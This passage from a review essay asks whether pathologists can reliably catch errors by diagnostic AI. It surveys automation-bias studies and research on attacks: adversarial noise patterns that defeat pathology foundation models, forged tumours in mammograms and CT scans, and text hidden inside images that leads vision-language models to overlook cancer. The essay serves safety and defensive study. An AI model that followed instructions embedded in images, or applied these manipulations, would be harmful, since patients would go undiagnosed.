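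Training with detection software might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that those who had learned with the software did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies.

Colonoscopy differs from pathology in ways that could matter. The doctor searches a moving image and has one chance to notice a growth, while a pathologist can reexamine a slide as often as necessary. Today's pathologists have also had plenty of practice without AI, since few American practices make the primary diagnosis from scans. Defenders of the pathologist's check can fairly say that the evidence for skill loss is thin and that laboratories can watch for it by testing pathologists without the model. Critics can fairly answer that most of today's pathologists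 trained before the models arrived, so their performance can't show how well the next generation will read alone.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of a complex automated system may take the blame for a failure over which they had only limited control. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers, and leaves the conditions that led to the failure unchanged.

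Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, describe how this might happen in a hospital. A junior doctor in a busy emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. Following the department's guideline, she consults an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system gives a 76% probability for one condition, the patient's symptoms broadly fit, and she starts the treatment. The patient has a different condition, for which the treatment is dangerous. Under the standard principles of negligence, she may be at fault if a specialist would have decided correctly, even though her employer had told her to use and trust the system.

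Holm and colleagues don't excuse a clinician who accepts obviously flawed advice, but they write that even conscientious clinicians will predictably act on wrong outputs. They think training and better design can reduce automation bias but not reliably remove it. They conclude that patients should receive compensation without having to prove fault, as in New Zealand.

Sánchez notes that while the standard of care remains unsettled, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for rejecting a right one. A doctor can also satisfy a rule that requires a human in the loop by countersigning a recommendation without examining it.

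Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can increase risk. It found that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and that the promise of oversight gives institutions a reason to adopt faulty algorithms they would otherwise have to fix or reject. In pathology, a regulator or hospital might accept weaker testing against perturbations because a pathologist will see the slide. The FDA already reasoned this way about Paige Prostate's ordinary errors. If pathologists catch few of the errors, the patient is left with a weaker model and very little protection from its mistakes.

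A defender would say that a pathologist reading a perturbed slide has much more control than the operators Elish had in mind, so it isn't obviously unfair to hold the pathologist responsible for missing a visible tumour. The crumple-zone objection is much stronger when the pathologist has nothing to check the output against, as with a risk score or a competent content manipulation.

Green's criticism is also compatible with effective verification. He proposed that institutions should have to show evidence that a planned form of oversight works before they rely on it. Defenders of the pathologist's check can accept that condition, but they then have to supply the evidence.

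### When the model does better alone

If pathologists make poor monitors, a hospital could help them monitor better or stop asking them to do it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, supports the second option. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. That second difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

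Combining people with AI gave better results than either alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse, presumably because they overruled it at the wrong times. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as choosing between diagnoses, while content-creation tasks showed gains.

A trial reviewed by Sánchez shows the same problem in medicine. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those using GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers didn't establish why the physicians failed to benefit, but suggested that some dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression.

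Some people use results like these to argue for autonomous use. They reason that if a model is more accurate than the clinicians who check it, each correction is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one, so patients would do better if clinicians left the model's result alone. Medicine already has an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease. In a trial with 900 people, it achieved 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, which met the targets set in advance with the FDA, and no specialist reviewed its results at the point of care.

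Defenders of the check can answer that the premise is false for some tasks, as it was in the British project on Barrett's oesophagus. They can also answer more generally that the experiments compare people and models on ordinary inputs, while an attack reverses the ranking by making a model that was better than the pathologist much worse on the altered slide. The meta-analysis found gains from combining people and models when the people were stronger, but it compared averages over whole tasks, whereas a pathologist facing an attack has to recognise the one case in which the usual ranking has changed.

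Which arrangement protects more patients then depends on how common attacks are. Let q be the share of cancers that an attacker targets. Suppose that on ordinary slides the check causes a extra missed cancers per 100, because pathologists sometimes wrongly overrule the model, and that on attacked slides it prevents b missed cancers per 100. The check saves more cancers than it costs when:

q > a / (a + b)

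In the previous section's example, an unreliable check caught about 36 of every 100 cancers, whether or not the attacked model would have found them, so b is 36. If a is 2, the check is worth having once attackers target more than one in 19 cancers (about 5%). If a is zero or negative, meaning that pathologists match or improve on the model on ordinary slides, the check is worth having even without attacks.

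Autonomy looks attractive on this calculation if models outperform the pathologists who use them and attacks are rare. But the calculation leaves out false alarms and treats q as fixed. An attacker who knows that no person will read the slide is more likely to succeed and so has more reason to try.

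## Whether a manipulated slide still looks right to a pathologist

Supporters and critics of pathologist verification both assume that a perturbed slide still shows the tumour to anyone who looks properly. This is plausible because the changes are small, but the researchers who attacked pathology models measured the effect on the models in great detail and did very little to measure the effect on people.

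A pathologist can fail on an altered image by giving the wrong diagnosis or by not noticing the alteration. A pathologist who finds the tumour in a perturbed image doesn't need to notice the alteration, but when the image's content has been manipulated, the patient depends on someone noticing.

### One pathologist and 20 tiles

Foote and colleagues trained a model to recognise tiles of breast tissue that contained tumour cells, and it had an AUROC of 0.96 on ordinary tiles. When they perturbed tiles one at a time, the model's answer changed every time, even when they altered only a fifth of the pixels or changed no pixel by more than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. They also added a single fixed pattern to tumour tiles that the model had classified correctly and that they hadn't used to make the pattern. This changed the model's answer on 319 of 376 tiles (85%).

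A pathologist was also tested on 20 tumour tiles that the model had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Without knowing the correct labels, the pathologist went through the original and altered versions twice, counting a tile as tumour if it contained at least five tumour cells. The pathologist recognised 17 of the originals the first time and 18 the second, and 18 of the altered tiles both times.

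This is what the premise predicts, but the test is too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy. If the pathologist's true success rate on altered tiles had fallen to 80%, they would still score 18 or more out of 20 about one time in five. All 20 tiles contained tumour, so a pathologist who answered "tumour" when in doubt would have done well, and nobody checked whether a perturbed benign tile might look malignant. The tiles may also have been easier than average, because the model had classified all of them correctly before they were altered.

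On the other hand, single tiles are harder to read than real slides, because a pathologist normally sees the surrounding glands as well.

Foote and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible to trained pathologists. They tested whether the pathologist's labels changed, which matters more for the patient, but not whether the pathologist could tell which tiles had been altered.

### How faint the changes are

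Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues examined when a person starts to see adversarial noise. They trained models to sort kidney cancers into three subtypes, using slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from a German hospital. One model was a convolutional network, which analyzes an image by combining small local patterns such as edges. Its AUROC was 0.960 on the original images and fell to 0.919, 0.749 and 0.429 under three attacks of increasing strength.

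The same kind of model did worse at telling two subtypes of stomach cancer apart. Its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.000 under the strongest of the three attacks, so it ranked nearly every pair of cases in the wrong order.

A medical doctor viewed three tiles, each perturbed at 50 strengths, without knowing which strength was which, and said whether any noise was visible. Noise made to mislead the convolutional network became visible at a strength of 0.19. The strongest of the three attacks had a strength of 0.0015, less than a hundredth of that threshold.

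One doctor and three tiles can't establish a threshold for pathologists in general. Someone who examines stained tissue every day, on a good screen, might notice much fainter noise. But the conclusion for these three attacks doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Even if a pathologist could see noise at a tenth of the doctor's threshold, the strongest attack would still be more than ten times too faint to see.

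On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving the altered tile would round the change away. The result therefore applies more directly to tampering with the numbers inside the software than to tampering with a stored scan. A change of one whole step would survive saving, though, and would still be nearly 50 times fainter than the doctor's threshold.

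### Why transformers resisted in 2022 and failed in 2026

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also attacked a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. On kidney cancer, the attack that lowered the convolutional network's AUROC to 0.429 lowered the transformer's only from 0.958 to 0.827. They concluded that transformers were inherently robust and recommended that developers of pathology products use them.

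Four years later, Wang and colleagues used a fixed pattern to cut a vision transformer's accuracy to 12%, about what guessing among the nine tissue types would achieve. The same pattern also lowered the accuracy of six other vision transformers that the researchers hadn't used in designing it. Virchow2 fell from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the damage came from the particular arrangement of the pattern.

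The two papers no longer seem to contradict each other once their attack strengths are on the same scale. Wang and colleagues report strength in steps from 0 to 255, while Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues use fractions. The table converts these fractions on the assumption that 1 means full brightness.

| Test | Largest change to any pixel (0 to 255 scale) | Effect on vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
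| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, strongest of the three faint attacks | about 0.4 | AUROC fell from 0.958 to 0.827; the label changed on 14% of tiles |
| Wang and colleagues, fixed pattern | 20 | accuracy fell from 97% to 12% on the model it was designed for |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues, much stronger attack | about 26 | the label changed on 61% of tiles |
| The doctor's threshold for seeing noise made to mislead a transformer | about 33 | not applicable |

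Wang and colleagues' pattern was about 50 times stronger than the attacks that the transformer mostly withstood in 2022. The 2022 transformer also failed when attacks were about as strong as Wang's pattern. Its label changed on 61% of tiles, compared with 64% for the convolutional network, so it had almost lost its advantage. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues reported this result but gave it little weight because they considered noise of that strength to be on the edge of visibility.

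The attacks also had different targets. The 2022 attack tried to change the model's final label, while Wang and colleagues' pattern disrupts a foundation model's image features. A version of their pattern aimed at the label did less harm to other models. Transformers seem to resist very faint changes better than convolutional networks, but the 2022 result gives no reason to expect them to resist a stronger, well-designed pattern.

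### When the noise becomes visible

The stronger attack is much closer to being visible. Wang and colleagues' pattern changes pixels by up to 20 steps, and the doctor's threshold for seeing transformer noise was about 33. That threshold comes from one person and three tiles, so the gap is too small to tell whether a pathologist would notice the pattern.

Wang and colleagues describe the altered colorectal tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals. When they applied the same pattern to tumour tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, they reported "clear visual perturbations" and a loss of accuracy. They didn't report testing either set on pathologists.

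The appearance of this pattern matters more than that of ordinary noise. Wang and colleagues note that it often contains dark specks resembling scattered cell nuclei. They think this happens because all the models have learned to respond to nuclei, so false ones mislead all of them. Pathologists also look at nuclei, judging a tumour partly by their number, size, darkness and variability.

At low strength, the specks are probably too faint to influence a pathologist. At a strength where they show, a pathologist might recognise an artefact and ask for a new scan, or might find it harder to judge a small group of suspicious cells. The pathologist would still recognise an obvious tumour, since specks cannot hide a field of fused and irregular glands, but might misjudge a borderline case.

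### Why readers and models stumble over different details

A study of mammograms helps explain why a person can read an image that has completely misled a model. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) blurred mammograms to remove fine detail and compared the effect on ten radiologists and five neural networks. All ten radiologists read the same 720 examinations, each blurred by a random amount.

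Blurring images of soft-tissue lesions, which include masses and distortions of the breast's structure, did not affect the radiologists' performance but worsened the networks' performance. The networks had used fine detail that the radiologists ignored, much of it outside the areas the radiologists considered suspicious.

The result was different for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. Blurring made both the radiologists and the networks perform worse, so Makino and colleagues couldn't conclude that the two use different features.

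In pathology, the pattern of glands is comparable to the soft-tissue lesions because it remains recognisable through a good deal of noise. Nuclear texture and dividing cells are closer to the microcalcifications. If the comparison holds, a visible perturbation would interfere with diagnoses that depend on fine nuclear detail before it affected those that depend on architecture. This needs testing on slides, because the analogy comes from another kind of image and from blurring, which removes detail, whereas an attack adds false detail.

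### From tiles to whole slides

Most of these figures are for tiles. Wang and colleagues also attacked SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides in words, using a pattern designed for its image-processing component. Its overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, a much smaller drop than on tiles.

The damage does carry through to the slide, but the figure is a poor guide to how much. SlideChat was wrong on nearly half of the questions before the attack, so it had less accuracy to lose than a model that starts at 97%. The damage was sometimes larger on individual questions. For oestrogen receptor status, which helps decide whether a breast cancer patient should have hormone treatment, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. A pathologist can't reliably check that answer by looking at an H&E slide.

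Combining many tiles didn't protect the models in the 2022 study either. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues averaged the results from 100 tiles per slide before calculating AUROCs, so the fall to 0.429 was measured per patient. Averaging helps when only a few tiles are wrong, but an attacker who can perturb the whole scan can push all the tiles' results in the same direction.

### Tampered mammograms

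Content manipulation puts the reader in a much weaker position. Zhou and colleagues altered 363 mammograms that a diagnostic model had classified correctly, and the model changed its diagnosis on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing a cancer changed the diagnosis on 42 of 44 images, and inserting one changed it on 209 of 319.

Five breast radiologists looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and said whether each was real, not real or uncertain. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The researchers had told them only that they would be judging mammograms, but the answer options showed that some might be fake. In a clinic, where nobody asks whether an image is real, radiologists would probably detect a smaller share.

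The radiologists also suspected genuine images. In an earlier round that contained only real mammograms, three of the five recognised no more than 60% of them as real. In the mixed round, the best detector among them spotted 71% of the altered images and recognised 94% of the genuine ones. Another recognised all the genuine images but caught only 35% of the altered ones. Half the images in the test were fake. If only one in 1,000 had been altered, a reader with the best detector's rates would wrongly suspect more than 80 genuine images for each altered one they caught.

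Training gave mixed results. The radiologists studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between them, and then judged a new set. Two improved at spotting altered images, from 51% to 65% and from 35% to 51%, but the first also became worse at recognising genuine images, falling from 65% to 49%. Two others hardly changed, and the least experienced radiologist fell from 44% to 27%.

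Zhou and colleagues didn't ask the radiologists for a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how many would have reported a false cancer or missed a real one. They also reduced the resolution of the images. It's uncertain how that would affect a clinical reading, although the two radiologists who also judged an even coarser set were more accurate overall on it.

### Tampered CT scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used software to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them. They asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose 80 scans without telling them that some were fake. Thirty scans had cancers added, 30 had cancers removed and 20 were genuine.

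The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with an added tumour. According to the paper's summary, they called 94% of the scans with a removed tumour healthy, although the results in its per-patient table work out to 90%. They performed well on the genuine scans, so the errors came from the tampering rather than the difficulty of the task. One radiologist noticed some noise near a removed tumour, but nobody reported anything else odd. A lung-screening model did no better. It found cancer in all 30 scans with an added tumour and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with a removed tumour.

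The radiologists thought that a third of the false cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up. More experienced radiologists rated the false tumours as more malignant.

Mirsky and colleagues then explained the attack and gave the same radiologists 20 more scans to check for tampering. According to the paper's summary, the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with an added cancer and 87% of those with a cancer removed. The warning helped more with additions because radiologists can examine an added tumour, whereas after a removal they have to notice that ordinary-looking tissue isn't quite right.

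Crude tampering was much easier to spot. When the researchers pasted copies of real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake. The copies didn't fit the surrounding anatomy, and their grain didn't match the rest of the scan. But the same radiologist called three of ten genuine cancers fake. The software available in 2019 had already removed the most obvious clues, and image generators have improved considerably since then.

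### Would pathologists do better?

Both experiments used radiologists, and slides differ from scans in ways that could help or hurt an attacker. Pathologists look at highly detailed colour images, so altered tissue has to look convincing at every magnification. A tumour may also extend across several slides, and an attacker removing it would have to alter all of them consistently. Removing a few malignant glands from one prostate core would take much less work.

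Some evidence suggests that people who work with tissue images can't rely on their eyes either. Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) concluded, in the words of their title, that *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*. Images generated from scratch differ from a real slide with one area changed, which could be harder to recognise as manipulated because most of it is genuine.

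Experience may not help much. In the mammogram study, the radiologist with 14 years of experience caught the fewest altered images, and one with seven years caught the most. In *When expertise fails*, 31 dermatologists looked at one AI-generated picture of vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, alongside three real photographs. Doctors in training spotted the fake more often than their senior colleagues. A single fake image is limited evidence, but neither study suggests that a laboratory could solve the problem by giving the scans to its most senior pathologist.

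### Instructions embedded in an image

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text, are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text inside an image and the model may follow it as an instruction.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, made 594 attempts to get four general-purpose models to ignore the cancer in images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. There were three images of each of six types, including H&E slides, CT scans and endoscopy pictures. Some attempts used instructions typed as ordinary text alongside the picture. Others put the instructions inside the picture itself, in normal, tiny or barely visible lettering, or inside another picture that the model had seen just before.

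The models sometimes missed the cancer even without the instructions. Adding them raised the share of answers that missed it by 33 percentage points for Claude 3 Opus, 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51 for Reka Core and 67 for GPT-4o. The average rise for the H&E slides was 61 points, but there were only three of these images. Faint lettering worked about as well as plain lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models.

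Clusmann and colleagues describe the faint and tiny lettering as not obvious to human observers, but they don't report testing this on anyone. They used 2024 models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. Researchers still treat the weakness as a current problem. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) examines it in software meant to advise surgeons.

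An embedded instruction is easier for a pathologist to deal with than a false tumour. The lettering doesn't need to overlap the tissue, so the cancer remains visible. If the pathologist notices the words, they can also tell that the slide was manipulated, which a pattern of noise would rarely reveal. The danger is greater when someone reads only the model's written description and never opens the image.

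### Which manipulations an unaided reading survives

A pathologist who reads a slide without seeing the model's output should reach the same diagnosis whether or not someone has added a faint perturbation. The direct test of this is very small, but the changes are far too faint for the doctor in the 2022 study to see, so a different result would be surprising. Embedded instructions should not change the diagnosis either, as long as they don't cover the tissue.

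It is less certain that a slide still looks right after a stronger perturbation, like the one that defeated the foundation models. A pathologist should still recognise an obvious cancer. For small or borderline cancers, the assumption that nothing has changed for the reader needs to be tested by having pathologists read whole slides that include benign and difficult cases. The test would also have to separate the effect of the altered image from the effect of the model's wrong output.

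A pathologist reading a slide unaided may catch a clumsy forgery but can't be relied on to catch competent manipulation of its content. The CT and mammogram studies suggest that even specialists who are looking for tampering miss a large share of good forgeries. When a forgery goes unnoticed, the pathologist and the model are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is no reassurance.

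Removing a tumour from a scanned slide is more dangerous than adding one. If a tumour is added, the pathologist may order an extra stain, and the newly stained tissue won't show one. If a tumour is removed, the scan looks benign, so nothing prompts the pathologist to go back to the glass slide.

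## How often a wrong model output changes the pathologist's diagnosis

A faint perturbation leaves the tissue readable, so it harms the patient mainly when the model's wrong output changes the pathologist's diagnosis. Researchers have studied how often this happens by showing wrong outputs to pathologists, radiologists and other clinicians and recording what they reported. In some experiments the model made the errors itself, and in others the researchers planted them. None of the experiments described here used an attacked model.

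A pathologist who makes a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong model output might have made the same mistake without the model. The more careful experiments therefore have each person read the same images with and without it, at least two weeks apart, and look for cases the person got right without the model and wrong with it. Researchers call such a case an accepted negative consultation.

### When the output is a number

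Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, counted negative consultations among 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an H&E image. Laboratories need this figure because genetic tests can fail on a sample with too few tumour cells. The threshold for direct DNA sequencing is 25%. If a pathologist wrongly places a sample above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

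Each participant made estimates for 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, for the same 20 with an AI model's estimate shown. The software also showed which cells the model had counted as tumour, so participants could check its estimate. The model and its errors were real. Rosbach and colleagues had trained it on one collection of breast cancer images and took the study images from three collections. It was accurate on about half of the study images and made substantial errors on the rest.

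With the model's help, the error of the average estimate fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when participants had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they worked against a countdown. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, participants crossed the 25% threshold to the model's side, correcting an earlier mistake in 29 cases and giving up a correct answer for a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 are about 7% of the assisted estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. They cite an earlier review that found 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

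The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including many that couldn't have produced this error because the model was right or the participant had already been wrong alone. The share of wrong outputs that misled someone must be higher. For example, if the model was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, participants saw 140 wrong outputs and were misled by 38 of them, or 27%.

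However, some of the 38 changes might have happened without the model, since people don't always give the same answer twice. The pathologist in Foote and colleagues' test, for example, labeled some unaltered tiles differently on the second viewing. Rosbach and colleagues didn't run a second round without the model, so they couldn't measure how often participants changed their minds on their own.

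Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used the same data to measure anchoring. They fitted a formula that predicts the assisted estimate from the participant's earlier estimate and the model's:

assisted estimate = constant + 0.55 × own estimate + 0.44 × model's estimate

If a pathologist working alone estimates 20% for a sample and then sees the model's figure of 40%, the formula without its constant gives a revised estimate of 0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40, or about 29%. The pathologist hasn't adopted the model's number, but the estimate has moved above the 25% threshold.

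Moving towards another estimate is often sensible, and splitting the difference is reasonable if the two estimates are independent and equally good. Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice. Worryingly, participants still moved towards the model's estimate when it was worse than their own, although not as far. If the same weights held during an attack, an output pushed 40 points too high would raise the pathologist's estimate by about 18 points. The weights might not hold for an output that looks absurd.

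In a larger experiment, the same pull improved pathologists' estimates. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist computer-aided diagnostic scoring of tumor cell fraction*, asked 69 pathologists at a Swiss national seminar to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in ten areas of colorectal cancer. The pathologists then repeated the estimates with a tool that coloured the cells it classified as tumour and gave a percentage. The spread of their estimates around the true value, which experts had established by counting cells, fell from 9.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Agreement among the pathologists rose from 0.80 to 0.93 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect.

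The improvement remained when the tool's figure was slightly wrong, but an attack could make the figure much less accurate. The pathologists had also given their own estimate during the same event, which they could compare with the tool's. That resembles a second read more than a concurrent one.

The closer agreement among pathologists is useful as long as the tool is roughly right. If an attack changed the tool's figure, a whole department could shift towards the same wrong number, and a colleague who had seen the same output would not be a reliable source of a second opinion.

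### What makes people rely on the output

Pathologists often work under time pressure, so Rosbach and colleagues gave participants ten seconds for half the images and blurred the picture as the time ran out, though participants could still answer afterwards. Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates. Their average error was larger with the countdown, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it. But the errors varied widely, and 19 cases in each group are too few to rule out chance.

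The evidence on anchoring under time pressure is firmer because it uses nearly all the estimates. With the countdown, the weight on the model's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on the participant's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that real time pressure comes from a long list of cases rather than a ten-second clock. A pathologist at the end of a heavy day might rely on the model more than these participants did, or might work later instead.

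More experienced participants relied on the model less. The researchers sorted participants into four groups, from under five years of experience to over 15, and scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the model) to 1 (adopting its figure). Each step up in experience lowered the score by 0.06, which puts the most experienced group about 0.18 below the least experienced. Only two participants had less than five years of experience, so the estimate depends mostly on differences among people who were already well trained. But in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews, even very experienced radiologists were right little more than half as often with wrong suggestions as with right ones. Moderately experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 81.3% with right suggestions to 24.8% with wrong ones.

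People who were confident in their unaided estimates relied on the model slightly less, a result on the border of statistical significance, but people who felt confident while using the model relied on it more. Seeing a similar figure on the screen may have made them feel surer, rather than confidence making them follow the model. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale when the model was present, and the Swiss pathologists' confidence rose from 3.67 to 4.17. A pathologist's certainty after looking at the output is therefore not a reliable sign that the check has worked.

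A wrong output may be hardest to resist when it agrees with a mistake the pathologist is already making. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect, which they call false confirmation, in the same experiment. They examined cases where the participant's estimate without the model was wrong. When the model was wrong in the same direction and within 15 percentage points of that estimate, the model's figure had a weight of 0.60 in the assisted estimate and the participant's had 0.25. When the two figures were further apart, the weights were 0.43 for the model and 0.47 for the participant.

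The exact weights are doubtful because two numbers that are close together are hard to separate statistically, and because Rosbach and colleagues kept only cases in which the assisted estimate was also wrong, which excludes people who avoided the error. But they also cite a study of ear infection assessments in which almost no doctors revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed. Those confirmed mistakes made up two-thirds of all errors in that study.

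An attack on a difficult slide may succeed through false confirmation, where the model's wrong output agrees with a mistake the pathologist is already inclined to make. A pathologist who is inclined to call a few odd glands benign may see no remaining reason to order a stain if the model doesn't flag the slide. A count of negative consultations would leave this case out, because it includes only correct diagnoses that the pathologist changed to wrong ones after seeing the model's output.

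### When the output is a diagnosis

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, studied the distinction between the two most common cancers that start in the liver, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. Surgeons may offer a liver transplant for hepatocellular carcinoma but often can't for cholangiocarcinoma. The study is old by AI standards, and its model was right only 84% of the time, but it provides some of the most detailed figures on what pathologists do with wrong outputs.

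Eleven pathologists and trainees at Stanford read 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart. They used an AI assistant for half the slides in the first round and for the other half in the second. They uploaded an area of the tumour they had chosen, and the assistant returned a probability for each diagnosis and a heatmap. Overall accuracy was 89.8% without the assistant and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

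That small overall change combined two large effects that nearly cancelled out. When the model was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis (right answers per wrong answer) were 4.3 times as high with the assistant as without it. When the model was wrong, the odds were about a quarter as high with the assistant (odds ratio 0.253, 95% confidence interval 0.126 to 0.507). Kiani and colleagues found both effects at every level of experience, including among specialists who diagnose these two cancers routinely.

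Wrong outputs did the most harm on difficult tumours. Pathologists grade a cancer by how far its cells have lost the appearance of normal tissue, and grade 3 liver cancers are the hardest to tell apart. When shown a wrong output, the pathologists correctly diagnosed 65.4% of grade 1 and 2 tumours but only 31.0% of grade 3 tumours. Guessing at random between the two diagnoses would be right 50% of the time, so on the hardest slides they were mostly following the model.

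Without the assistant, the pathologists were right on 91.7% of grade 1 and 2 slides and 76.0% of grade 3 slides. Those figures cover every slide of each grade, including the many that the model got right. If the model tended to fail on the more confusing slides within a grade, the gap between 91.7% and 65.4% overstates the harm from the wrong output. The odds ratio of 0.253 is a fairer measure because it compares readings of the same slides.

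*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes a more recent experiment on biopsies from the larynx, where the main danger is missing an invasive carcinoma. Eight pathologists from different French hospitals read 115 slides with and without a model, in random order. They classified each slide as normal or benign tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia means abnormal cells that may become cancer. The model gave a diagnosis, a confidence score and a heatmap.

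Assistance improved the detection of carcinoma, the result that matters most. The eight pathologists each read 39 slides showing carcinoma, for 312 readings in each round. They found the carcinoma in 82.7% of readings alone and 88.8% with the model, so they missed it about 54 times without the model and 35 times with it.

In 15 of the 35 remaining misses, the model correctly classified the slide as carcinoma, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist overruled it and reported high-grade dysplasia. In another 19, the model and the pathologist were both wrong.

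Those 19 misses came from only six slides, which matches the number of carcinomas the model missed, judging from its sensitivity of 84.6%. Eight pathologists read each slide, making 48 readings with a dangerous wrong output. The pathologists caught the carcinoma in 29 of those readings, or about 60%.

The model seems to have caused only five of the 19 misses, those in which the same pathologist had recognised the carcinoma when reading without the model. In the other 14, the pathologist missed the carcinoma both times. On this count, the wrong output changed the diagnosis in about one reading in ten. Five cases are very few, and in some of them the pathologist may have changed their mind between readings for reasons unrelated to the model.

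Some misses were more serious than others. One head and neck specialist accepted the model's reading of high-grade dysplasia, which is a less harmful mistake than calling a carcinoma benign. Another specialist rejected the model's reading of low-grade dysplasia and chose high-grade. A recently qualified pathologist and one without specialist training accepted the model's readings of low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue.

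False alarms caused fewer problems, as supporters of pathologist review would expect. The model classified three high-grade dysplasias as carcinoma, two of them with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three.

Overall, the pathologists disagreed with the model in 32% of the assisted readings, but only about 30% of those disagreements corrected a mistake by the model. In many of the others, the model was right and the pathologist was wrong, mostly over the minor distinction between normal tissue and low-grade dysplasia, so a pathologist who often overrules a model isn't necessarily good at recognising when to do it.

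### Errors that the researchers chose

A model's own mistakes depend on which cases are hard for it to classify. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers chose which outputs would be wrong, which is closer to an attack. The sharp fall in accuracy among very experienced radiologists is therefore important, but it has limits. The radiologists rated how suspicious each mammogram looked on a scale with several categories, and moving one category towards the suggestion is easier than overlooking an obvious tumour. The comparison was also with correct suggestions, which probably helped, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone.

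Rosbach and colleagues cite a similar experiment in pathology. Experts used AI-generated labels to mark dividing cells, which pathologists count to judge how fast a tumour is growing. The researchers had deliberately included false labels, and the experts failed to reject a significant number of them. This is discouraging because each label pointed to a cell that the expert could look at.

Warning doctors that AI makes mistakes may not be enough. Sánchez reviews a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. The researchers put serious errors into the suggestions that half the physicians received for three of the cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done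 worse.

People can also lose trust in a bad model. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues had 40 radiographers and 54 radiography students look for injuries and disease in X-rays of arms and hands. The model they used had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations. Each participant judged three examinations, giving an opinion on each image before seeing the model's heatmap and then its diagnosis. The model's feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the model was wrong or when students judged abnormal images.

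The participants' trust in the model fell during the study, even though nobody told them the right answers. This is some evidence that users would become suspicious of an attack that corrupted many outputs, but not that they would suspect one aimed at a single patient.

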